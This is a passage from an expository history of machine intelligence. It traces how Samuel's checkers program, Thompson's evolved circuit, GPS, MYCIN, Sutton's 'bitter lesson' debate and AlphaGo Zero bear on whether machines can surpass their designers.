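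Ashby gave a similar answer in a journal article the same year. The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected papers, relates it to the argument from design. That argument infers a God from the order in nature, on the grounds that a thing cannot show more design than its maker put in. Ashby thought a machine could show more if it used information from its own experience. Its true designer would then be its builder and the environment together.

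### Selection in two stages

Ashby extended the argument from chess to all intellectual work in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He wanted machines that could solve social and economic problems too hard for any person to solve. He thought waiting for a genius would not help, since intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. The Romans might have tried to breed stronger slaves, but people gained real physical power only when they learned to control engines. Ashby hoped machines could increase intellectual power in the same way.

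Ashby first treated intelligence as selection, meaning picking the right option from a set of possible ones. Producing the options is easy. He took the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50, there are about 2^73 strings of that length, so 73 binary digits can specify this one. He then imagined reading the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as binary digits. By his calculation, the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They produce false equations just as readily. A child who learns mathematics stops writing the false ones, and in that sense becomes less productive and more selective.

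Ashby then answered the critic who held that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He compared this critic to a medieval engineer who knew about levers and pulleys and concluded that no machine could give out more work than a man put in. But a man who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running. He does a little work to lift the coal, and the burning coal supplies the energy that runs the factory. Energy is conserved at both stages, but the amounts can be very different.

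Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, which then picks out the stones. In Ashby's most exact example, a man who needs a plumber knows of two, Brown and Green, and chooses Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Both have selected the same plumber, but the secretary selected from a much larger set.

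Ashby's example shows only that a designer can direct a selection without personally having the information it requires, but something still has to supply that information. The secretary can choose only because she hears the name "Green" and has a directory, compiled by other people, that links names to numbers. The directory supplies the extra bits, much as coal supplies the factory's extra power.

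To make the second stage automatic, Ashby joined two systems so that each affected the other. One was the system with the problem, such as an economy. The other was a selector, built to come to rest only when the economy met certain conditions, such as having fewer than 100,000 people out of work. Until then, the selector would keep making changes. The combined system could settle only when both parts were at rest, so any state in which it settled would be a solution.

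Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It consisted of four boxes of components that affected one another through feedback, with four needles that were supposed to stay at the centre. A bystander could change the settings at random. If the needles then became unstable, the machine tried new combinations of settings until they came to rest in the middle. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, without working out which would succeed. Choosing one of 300,000 is a selection of about 18 bits, though the machine's actual selection was smaller if several combinations worked. Centring the needles had no practical use, so the Homeostat shows only that the principle works.

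Ashby also proved that if the system settles, it settles on a solution. He didn't prove that it ever will settle, and he spent the second half of the paper on how long the search might take. Suppose a solution has a thousand parts with a hundred possibilities each. At one combination a second, trying them all would take a number of years with almost two thousand digits, and a faster machine would make no noticeable difference. If the searcher can find the right value for each part separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day. In the best case, where every test rules out half of the remaining combinations, it needs about 6,644.

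Real problems fall somewhere between these extremes. Ashby expected many of them to be manageable for two reasons. Small changes in a cause usually produce small changes in the result, so a searcher can tell where to look next. Large systems also often break up for a while into nearly independent parts. But independence between parts also lets people make good use of notebooks and colleagues, so his machine would have the most trouble with some of the problems people find hardest.

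### Why a limit on information is not a limit on ability

Information theorists can now state the objection about randomness exactly. Let K(y) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces y, the same measure that Legg and Hutter applied to environments. If a program p turns an input x into an output y, then

K(y) ≤ length(p) + length(x) + c

where c is small by comparison. The proof is short. The program and its input, with a brief instruction to run one on the other, already make up a program that produces y, so the shortest such program cannot be longer than that. A program's output therefore cannot contain much more algorithmic information than the program and its input.

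This does not prove the strong claim, even though the designer writes the program. One reason is that the input includes everything that reaches the machine while it runs, such as its opponents' moves or readings from its instruments, and none of this has to pass through the designer's mind. Random numbers also count as input, so they add information in this technical sense, but not information about chess.

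The other reason is that algorithmic information is a poor measure of ability. A few pages of random digits contain more of it than the first million digits of pi, because a short program can compute pi, while the random digits have no description much shorter than themselves. Perfect chess play contains very little, because a short program could follow every line of play to the end of the game and then choose the best move. A weak player could write that program, and it would play perfectly, but it would take far too long to run.

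Such a program lacks what the physicist Charles Bennett called logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from a description close to the shortest possible. Bennett's example was an ephemeris, a table of the daily positions of the Moon and planets over many years. It contains no more information than the laws of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner a great deal of calculation. A list of coin tosses is full of information but shallow, because a computer can only copy it out. Someone who writes a short program and runs it for a long time can therefore get results they could never have worked out themselves, without breaking the limit on information.

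*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) addresses the same gap by studying what an observer with limited computing power can get out of data. One of its examples uses cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that a fixed rule updates repeatedly. In the standard theory, applying such a rule cannot increase the total information. For an observer with limited computing power, though, rule 15 produces little information, rule 30 produces a lot that looks random, and rule 54 produces both randomness and structure that the observer can learn.

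The limit on information therefore does not support the strong claim. A designer can go beyond what they know by giving a machine time to compute or access to the world. Two early systems went beyond what their designers knew, one mainly through computing and the other mainly through contact with a physical object.

### A checkers program that learned to beat its author

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. The computer needed eight to ten hours of playing time to do this.

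A program that searched checkers to the end would play perfectly, but Samuel estimated that the search would take 10^21 centuries, even at three choices every billionth of a second. His program therefore looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and went further when captures were pending. It scored the positions it reached by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight, and chose its move assuming the opponent would also play well.

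Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions with the scores its search had given them. If a search three moves deep ended at a stored position whose score came from an earlier three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. After storing about 53,000 positions, it played very good openings but had improved little in the middle of the game. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. Its improvement is close to the kind of success Ashby had excluded, because the program gained by looking further ahead without changing how it evaluated positions.

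The other kind of learning changed how the program scored positions. Samuel listed 38 features that might matter, and the program used 16 of them at a time. He split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. At each turn, Alpha compared the score it had given a position with the score it got one turn later by looking ahead. If the first score was 5 and the later one was 9, Alpha had probably undervalued the position. It then tended to give more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. A feature that repeatedly proved least useful went to the back of a queue, and Alpha tried another in its place.

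Beta kept its weights fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. Samuel treated three losses by Alpha as a sign that its learning had gone wrong, so the program then removed Alpha's most important feature from the score. This was an early form of self-play, the method AlphaGo Zero used decades later to surpass the best human Go players.

In the first test, all the weights started equal and Alpha played Beta 28 times. Alpha played extremely poorly in the first seven games and still rather badly in the next seven. Good amateurs who then tried the program called it "tricky but beatable", and by the last seven games people described it as a better-than-average player. Alpha's five losses in those last seven games don't show that it was getting worse, because Beta improved whenever it copied Alpha's weights.

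Part of the program's strength still came from looking ahead, so it isn't a pure example of what Ashby asked for. But the rules for looking ahead stayed the same during these games. The program improved because its weights changed, and Samuel had not known what they should be. When it played itself, the program received nothing from outside except its starting set-up. It used computing time to turn the rules of checkers into better judgement, as Bennett's idea of depth would lead us to expect.

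Samuel had still contributed a lot. He wrote the learning procedure, a task researchers have since also given to automatic search, and he supplied the features. He wanted the program to invent its own features but found no satisfactory way to make it do so, although Ashby had said that nothing is easier than generating new ideas. A program can select only from the ideas that its designer or some process gives it. Samuel also set the goal by specifying that having more pieces than the opponent was good. He noted that if he had reversed the sign of this piece advantage, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

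Samuel's checkers program beat him, which is enough to refute the idea that a program can never play better than its programmer, but does not show that a program can outplay everyone. The program later won against one of the best American players of the time, though a single game is weak evidence. In his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported great improvement but admitted that the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

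### A circuit that nobody drew

Samuel chose the features of his program, but Adrian Thompson (1997), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, left almost the whole design to a process modelled on natural selection. Thompson, who worked at the University of Sussex, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made up of a grid of small cells. A user can set what each cell does and which neighbouring cells it takes input from. Thompson used a corner of ten by ten cells. A string of 1,800 bits described all their settings, so there were 2^1800 possible circuits, a number with 542 digits.

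The circuit had to tell two tones apart. Its output had to stay at one voltage when it received a square wave of 1 kHz (a thousand cycles a second) and at another when it received one of 10 kHz. An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock or other timing parts, but Thompson provided none. Each cell reacted within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted a thousandth of a second, and many people thought the task was impossible.

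Thompson began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts, each of one of two tones, and measured the output. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The computer copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 by combining and slightly altering strings from the current generation, favouring those with high scores. Testing one generation took about four minutes, and the whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson was busy with another project.

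None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best of them produced a constant voltage whichever tone it received. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output, and by generation 650 its responses to the two tones had begun to differ. At generation 3,500, the output looked right on the screen apart from rare spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100.

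This gradual progress depended on how Thompson scored the circuits. In earlier experiments, he had recorded only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold, and evolution had failed. He needed a measure that rewarded very small improvements, which fits Ashby's point that search is much quicker when small changes have small effects.

To find out which cells the final circuit used, Thompson held the outputs of cells constant and checked whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output. Holding one of them constant severely disrupted the circuit, although that cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

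Human engineers avoid such effects. Thompson wrote that to design the circuit on paper, a person would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it, and would have to consider them all at every stage. Engineers instead divide a system into parts that they can understand separately, and restrict how the parts affect one another. Halford's experiments on how many variables people can relate at once suggest why they work this way. The evolved circuit is therefore some of the best evidence for the weak claim, since it worked using a kind of design that engineers avoid because they cannot reason about it. Thompson thought that the circuit used much less silicon than a human design would have needed, but conceded that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

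A circuit that exploits the physics of its chip may stop working when physical conditions change. The chip's temperature had varied by about 10°C during evolution. Thompson later warmed it with a light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit worked perfectly within the original range, but its output began to flicker outside it. When he loaded the circuit onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new location, and a hundred more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

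Later retellings have exaggerated these results. For example, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, claims that the circuit worked only at the specific temperature of the laboratory. The dependence on individual chips is real, though. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter loaded one simple hand-made oscillator onto four supposedly identical chips, and it ran at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of almost 6%. This line of work had halted for years because the manufacturer soon stopped making Thompson's chip, and they resumed it on a newer model. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a repeat of Thompson's experiment that produced a working tone discriminator on modern hardware, so his success was not a fluke of one chip.

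The chip filled the role that Ashby had given to the environment. Thompson's procedure was simple, and he specified none of the final settings. The silicon's behaviour, which the procedure measured about 250,000 times, determined which strings were better than others.

The environment can also contribute things that the designer does not want. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, retell an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, without the capacitors that normally set its rhythm. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but it was a radio receiver, which they had not thought of, rather than the oscillator they needed. It used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. The score covered only two thousandths of a second at a time, and the amplified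 signal looked steady enough over that period.

### What Samuel and Thompson could explain

Samuel could explain every step his program took. The program regularly printed its most important features and their weights, and he used the printouts to find faults. For example, he found that an opponent's bad moves misled the program, so he changed the learning procedure to correct this.

He had more trouble explaining why good weights worked. During the first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight. Two of them later returned to the top with their signs reversed, so the program counted against a position what it had earlier counted in its favour. Samuel had found some features by accident, including a measure of how widely the pieces were spread around a diagonal of the board. He also could not program some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use, because he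 had failed to define them. The program became a better player than Samuel, although he could not explain the game as an expert would and the program contained no such explanation.

Thompson understood the process that had produced his circuit, but at first could only guess how the circuit worked. Further study explained much of it. When the input voltage goes high, all activity in the circuit stops within about 20 billionths of a second, and it stays stopped while the input is high. When the input drops, the circuit settles within 200 billionths of a second on the correct output for the length of the pulse that has just ended. Something in the chip must therefore keep a trace of how long the pulse lasted, even though no signal is moving. The cells with no connection to the output lie on or beside paths where the exact delay of a signal matters.

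A computer simulation of the circuit failed to tell the tones apart, and so did a copy built from separate chips. Thompson could not explain how the chip measures time, which was the hard part of the task. One guess is that a small electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the silicon during each pulse, but nobody has confirmed it. Thompson could explain how the rest of the circuit turns the trace into a steady output. He also had a good reason to trust the circuit over long periods, since every pulse resets it to the same stable state and leaves little chance for errors to accumulate.

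## Programs built from people's reports of their own thinking

Samuel could not define some of the concepts that expert checkers players seemed to use, so he left them out of his program. Other researchers thought they could get such knowledge by listening to people solve problems or by interviewing them about their work. This was one of the main ways of building intelligent programs from the late 1950s to the 1980s, and AI research has never copied human thought more directly.

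### Listening to people solve problems

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, gave students twelve rules for rewriting logical expressions and asked them to think aloud while turning one expression into another. One student considered a rule that would have removed half of his expression, but rejected it because he would have lost a letter he needed.

In the method Waterman and Newell describe, someone transcribes such a recording, and the researcher then infers the mental steps that would produce the person's words. The aim was a theory that would do more than describe. In *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell compared the scientist to a curious spectator at a magic show, who wants to predict what the magician will do and to know which processes and mechanisms produce the rabbit.

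This method requires less of people than Nisbett and Wilson's interviews did. The students only had to say what they were thinking at that moment, and the researcher worked out the causes. But the recordings can capture only what a person attends to. The student could say which rule he was considering, though probably not why that rule had come to mind before the other eleven.

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw built the General Problem Solver (GPS) around a pattern they found in people's problem-solving. People compare what they have with what they want, pick out a difference and look for something that will reduce it. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis. GPS needed a list of possible operations and a table showing which differences each one reduces. If GPS could not yet apply an operation, it created a subgoal of making that possible.

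A teaching page, *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, includes a small example. The program has to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It proceeds as follows:

1. It compares the whole expressions and finds R on the wrong side. The table links differences in position to a rule that lets the two sides of an "and" or an "or" change places. Applying the rule gives "(if not P, then Q) and R".
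2. R is now in the right place, so the program compares the other halves, "if not P, then Q" and "Q or P". One contains "if... then" and the other "or". The table offers two rules that might help.
3. The first rule can make an "or" only out of an "and". The program would have to turn "if... then" into "and" before using it, which is no easier than the original problem, so it drops this rule.
4. The second rule turns "if not P, then Q" directly into "P or Q". The expression is now "(P or Q) and R".
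5. P and Q are in the wrong order, so the program uses the first step's rule again and gets "(Q or P) and R". It finds no more differences and stops.

Newell and Simon compared GPS's steps with the transcripts. Some stretches matched well, but in others the student did things GPS did not, such as working on both halves of an expression at once or wishing he had done an earlier step differently.

GPS was called general because its method contained nothing specific to logic. Newell and George Ernst later applied it to eleven kinds of task, including calculus problems and the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. But for each task a person had to write down the possible operations and the differences that mattered, and much of the difficulty of a problem lies in finding these. The designers could also solve all of these problems themselves, so GPS provides little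 evidence for or against the strong claim.

### A copy of human short-term memory

Newell later modeled thought with production systems. A production is a rule that applies when certain conditions hold, such as "if the goal is to add two numbers and the last digits are 7 and 8, write 5 and carry 1". The computer repeatedly looks for a rule whose conditions match the contents of a memory, carries out the rule and updates the memory.

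In the versions meant to model human psychology, Newell kept this memory about as small as a person's. It held a short list, and when the list was full, each new item pushed an old one off the end. Suppose such a model has room for four items and is adding 47 and 38. After the first column, it holds the goal, the 5 it has written, the carried 1 and the next pair of digits, 4 and 3. If a distraction pushes out the carried 1, the model answers 75 instead of 85, a mistake people also make.

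A psychologist counts the mistake in the model's favour. Engineers who wanted correct answers kept the rules but dropped the limit, so their systems could store as many facts as the computer had room for. These programs had no such limit unless someone added it, even though the engineers themselves could still hold only about four things in mind.

### Turning specialists' knowledge into rules

Expert systems were programs that gave advice in a narrow field using rules drawn from specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, often before a laboratory had identified the infection. Its developers write in *The Problem of Evaluation* that they did not intend MYCIN to simulate human problem solving in any formal way. They wanted the program to have specialists' knowledge, whether or not it used that knowledge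 as a specialist would.

*Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter on the project, gives a sample rule for identifying *Bacteroides*. A rod-shaped bacterium is probably *Bacteroides* if it does not hold a certain stain, grows without oxygen, came from the patient's blood, and probably entered the body through the gut. The person who typed in the rule rated its certainty at 9 out of 10. MYCIN then printed the rule back in its own format and prompted the person to confirm that the meaning was right.

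MYCIN stored the rating as 0.9. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, the program combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). For example, strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, because the second rule closed half of the gap between 0.6 and 1, the value for certainty.

A programmer called a knowledge engineer worked with the specialist. The specialist proposed a rule, and the engineer added it to the program and reran old cases to see whether any of the results had got worse. If any had, they discussed the problem and tried again. If not, the specialist tried new cases until one exposed a fault, and they repeated the process. They stopped only when the program had handled many new cases without trouble.

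In MYCIN's first two formal tests, specialists approved of about 75% of its advice. The developers found this hard to interpret because the assessors knew they were judging a computer, which may have made them stricter, and because nobody knew what score a human specialist would have received.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues solved both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and three less experienced people each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions, who did not know that one source was a program, then judged these recommendations and the treatment each patient had actually received.

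| Source of the treatment | Judged acceptable | Cases in which it missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Research fellow in infectious diseases | 60% | 1 of 10 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 55.5% on average | 2 of 50 |
| Resident (a doctor in training) | 45% | 1 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

MYCIN scored highest, with 52 favourable ratings out of 80, but the best of the five specialists received 50. With only ten cases, this lead is not evidence that MYCIN was better than the best specialists. The result does show that a program built from human knowledge can do at least as well as most specialists in its field. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the breadth of MYCIN's rules, which drew on several specialists, published reports and hundreds of hospital records. MYCIN also checked for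 every disease in its rules, including rare ones that a busy doctor might not think of.

MYCIN's developers could fully explain its advice by tracing any recommendation to particular rules, but hospitals never adopted it for routine use.

### Why the knowledge was hard to get

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on several expert systems, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck of the field. A computer could apply hundreds of rules quickly, but people had to find, word and test each rule, largely through conversation.

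*Knowledge Engineering* gives several reasons why this was slow. The engineer knew much less about the subject than the specialist did, and the words that specialists use with beginners are often too vague for solving hard problems. MYCIN's developers had also hoped that a specialist could add a rule without studying the existing ones. But some specialists could choose a certainty rating only by comparing the new rule with similar rules, and sometimes they had to learn how the program would use it. The more rules affect one another, the more a person has to consider before adding another. Halford found that people are bad at this kind of problem.

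The developers tried to speed up the work with TEIRESIAS, a program that helped specialists find and correct faulty rules themselves. The developers considered the experiment a success, but the specialists never routinely used the whole program.

Better tools could not extract knowledge that specialists could not put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was that we can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others but usually can't say how. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly observes that people can recognise someone from a picture less than 32 pixels across, even if they have never seen the person at so young an age.

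According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Human Insights for Machine Smarts*, people who describe a face in words are worse at picking it out of a group later. When the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and her colleagues gave language models a version of this task, the models also did worse if they had to write out their reasoning. But writing out the reasoning sometimes helped on a logic exercise.

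In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or in checkers, but much harder to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He argued that evolution has refined animals' ability to see and move over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills take no conscious effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and still takes work.

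If Moravec was right, researchers who relied on people's reports of their thinking had a misleading sample of it. People can report the slow, deliberate steps of a logic problem because those steps are unusual. They have little to report about vision or ordinary movement, so these skills can seem simple. Engineers have since got programs to recognise faces very well by training neural networks on large collections of photographs, without first finding out how people do it.

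### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general warning from this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He described a recurring pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and helps in the short term. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses much more computation for search and learning.

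Sutton's reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as though they will always have the same amount. Suppose hand-written knowledge helps a program as much as ten times more computing power would. If the price of computing halves every two years, a simpler program can catch up in less than seven years at no extra cost. This works only if the simpler program improves with more computation. MYCIN would have gained almost nothing from a computer a thousand times faster, because it would have given the same advice, only sooner.

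Sutton's first example is chess, where the methods that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. This dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they objected that "brute force" was not a general strategy and that people did not play chess that way. The example is less clear-cut than Sutton makes it sound, because Deep Blue's engineers also gave it about 8,000 features for judging positions, and grandmasters helped them prepare it.

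Speech recognition supports him better. In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in which many entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models. These treat speech as a series of hidden states, such as the sounds a speaker intends, each of which produces measurable signals with some probability. A computer can estimate the probabilities from recordings, then search for the most likely series of states behind a new recording. These statistical methods won out and gradually took over computer research on language. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, later relied even less on human knowledge of speech.

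Researchers once wrote vision programs to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed features of small image patches. Sutton notes that researchers have since discarded all of these methods and that modern neural networks work much better. The turning point came in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs had five guesses at the main object in a photograph. A neural network failed on 15.3% of the images, while the best entry from another team, which used hand-designed features, failed on 26.2%.

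Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building in "how we think we think". The chess researchers in his examples drew on their own sense of how to play, but knowledge of the vocal tract's shape came from speech scientists who studied it with instruments. His lesson therefore applies to more than people's reports of their own thinking, and it needs more evidence than a few well-chosen successes. The Association for Psychological Science mentions a counterexample, in which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues predicted the spread of flu better than Google's big-data algorithms by using only the most recent observation. A lot of old data can mislead when conditions change quickly.

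### Replies to Sutton

A week after Sutton's essay, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that researchers had only shifted their ingenuity to other tasks. Someone still has to design the network, choose how to train it and collect the data, and labelling millions of pictures also builds in human knowledge.

His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for vision. Its designers knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so they made the network slide the same small detectors across the whole image. Connecting every pixel in a 100-by-100 image to each of 10,000 units takes 100 million adjustable numbers, while a sliding detector five pixels square needs only 25. Sutton had already accepted convolution as one of the few ideas built into modern networks.

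Google researchers tested how much this idea matters in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They replaced convolution with a transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge about images. After training on about 1.3 million images, it scored a few percentage points lower than comparable convolutional networks. After training on 300 million, it matched or beat them. Enough data made up for the missing knowledge, as Sutton would have predicted. But people had chosen the transformer and assembled the images, as Brooks would have pointed out. In 2026 people still make many such choices, although AI systems now do some of the work.

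Brooks also thought the cost of ever more computation would make Sutton's approach impractical. So far he has been wrong, because companies have paid for the computation. He made a better point about energy, noting that the computers in a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on about 20.

Another reply is that neural networks came from the study of minds. The Association for Psychological Science points out that the psychologists Jay McClelland and David Rumelhart built early models of perception, memory and language, and that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, trained in psychology. This is a good argument against the view that AI researchers should ignore people altogether. It is a weaker defense of programs built from people's reports, because people can't discover neurons by describing their thoughts.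 Researchers based the networks on a rough idea of how brains are built and relied on learning for the rest.

Brenden Lake and colleagues defended human-like structure more directly in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They compared people with a program that had learned to play Atari video games. After about 924 hours of practice at the game Frostbite, the program scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had practised for two hours. Lake and colleagues thought machines would learn faster if they understood something about objects and people's goals, as children do, and could build new ideas from familiar parts.

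Part of this has come true in a way that fits Sutton's view. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people did, without any researcher writing a child's knowledge of objects into it, though it first needed far more training data than any child receives. This does not refute Lake and colleagues, who had left open whether machines should start with such knowledge or learn it. Lake and Marco Baroni later trained a network on many small exercises in combining new words, as in "jump twice". It did as well as people, and sometimes better, so the right training can produce a human-like skill that nobody built in. The case for building in structure is now strongest where data are scarce or expensive.

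Researchers also still use people's reports more modestly, as a source of ideas. Grosse (2013), in *Introspection in AI*, accepts most of the objections to introspection. For example, the cognitive scientist Jeff Shrager spent three years training as a molecular biologist and found no instance of the far-reaching analogies that his colleagues thought essential to discovery. Still, Grosse and his colleagues noticed that when they built a statistical model by hand, they started with a simple one, looked at what it failed to explain and added a part to cover that. They wrote a program that searches for models this way. By 2013 they had tested the idea with experiments, and Grosse was trying to prove mathematically why it worked.

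### The cost of copying people

Speech research provides the clearest evidence about the strong claim. The researchers who wrote rules about sounds and those who estimated probabilities from recordings had equally small working memories and equally poor insight into their own minds. The second group succeeded because their method did not require them to know how they understood speech. The limit applied to designs that depend on what people can report, and researchers got past it by changing the method.

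The case for the weak claim is good but easy to overstate. Sutton blames researchers' attachment to human ways of thinking for decades of wasted effort, but for much of that time they had few alternatives. The Stanford group had to fit its early programs in 64K of memory, less than an ordinary photograph takes up today. Nobody could have trained a modern vision network on such a machine, so writing rules was reasonable.

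Bias is a better explanation where researchers resisted a method that already worked, as the chess specialists did in 1997. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem*, Cassimatis illustrates how a whole field could do this by imagining that the Wright brothers had to satisfy scientists who judged every flying machine by how closely it matched data on birds. Their aeroplane would have failed that test because its wings did not flap, and they might have spent decades studying flapping before they discovered the principles of flight. Cassimatis wanted to understand the human mind, but he still thought that demanding a close match to human behaviour could delay that understanding.

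## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned without human games

DeepMind's first AlphaGo program learned the board game Go by predicting the moves of expert human players, and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. DeepMind then built a program that trained without any human games and became much stronger than the first.

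Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules are short, but it is hard to tell who is ahead. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go. Programs instead had to learn the game from records of human play or from self-play.

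### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program built around a single neural network. Given a position, the network outputs *p*, a list of probabilities for the 361 points on the board and the option to pass, and *v*, a prediction of the result for the player to move, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The network starts with random weights, so *p* and *v* are useless at first.

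The program then repeats a loop:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores 1,600 lines of play. At every step in a line, it takes the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *p*/(1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of times the search has already tried the move. The search therefore begins with moves the network rates as likely and shifts towards those that turn out well.
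2. **Count.** The share of the search that went to each move gives a new list of probabilities, π.
3. **Play.** The program uses π to choose moves for both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the result, *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. **Train.** The program adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − π·log *p* + *c*‖θ‖².
5. **Test.** The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

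The formula in the fourth step has three parts. The first is small when the network predicted the game's result correctly, and the second is small when its move probabilities match those of the search. The third penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

Suppose there are three legal moves, and *p* gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the 100 lines of play searched, 20 start with the first move, 75 with the second and 5 with the third, so π is 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The search has found that the second move is better than the network estimated. Here −π·log *p* is about 1.12, and it would fall to its minimum, 0.69, if *p* equaled π. If *v* was 0.2 and the player went on to win, (*z* − *v*)² is 0.64. Raising *v* to 0.5 would cut it to 0.25.

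The loop can improve without a stronger teacher because the network plays better with search than without it. A move chosen after examining 1,600 continuations is usually better than the network's immediate choice. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the final version scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Training brings the network's initial estimates closer to the search results, so the next search starts from better estimates and produces better results.

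Search alone could also reinforce the network's mistakes, since it relies on the network's forecasts. The results of finished games correct these mistakes, because the rules determine who won regardless of what the network forecast. Roughly, the network can first learn to judge positions near the end of a game, where the result is only a few moves away. Searches from slightly earlier positions can then rely on those judgements, and so on back towards the opening.

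A program that practises only against itself may not improve steadily, because it can learn to exploit its latest habits while forgetting how to deal with older ones. Earlier researchers had warned of this problem, but Silver and colleagues saw smooth improvement throughout training.

Samuel's checkers program had also learned by looking ahead, but it used features that Samuel supplied. AlphaGo Zero's network received only the positions of the stones, recent moves and whose turn it was, and developed its own features. In both programs, self-play added no outside facts about good play, so the improvement came from computing time.

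### Learning from people and learning alone

DeepMind also trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves, using games from an online Go server. On positions from professional games, this network's choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training. Yet the self-taught player, which had started from random moves, was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours.

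The human-trained network was better at predicting people's moves, which is what it had been trained to do. But a network that learns to copy people's moves also copies their mistakes, and more training of the same kind won't remove them. The self-taught network may even have been better at predicting who would win professional games. The paper's table lists its average error as 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network, though a sentence in the text reverses the two figures.

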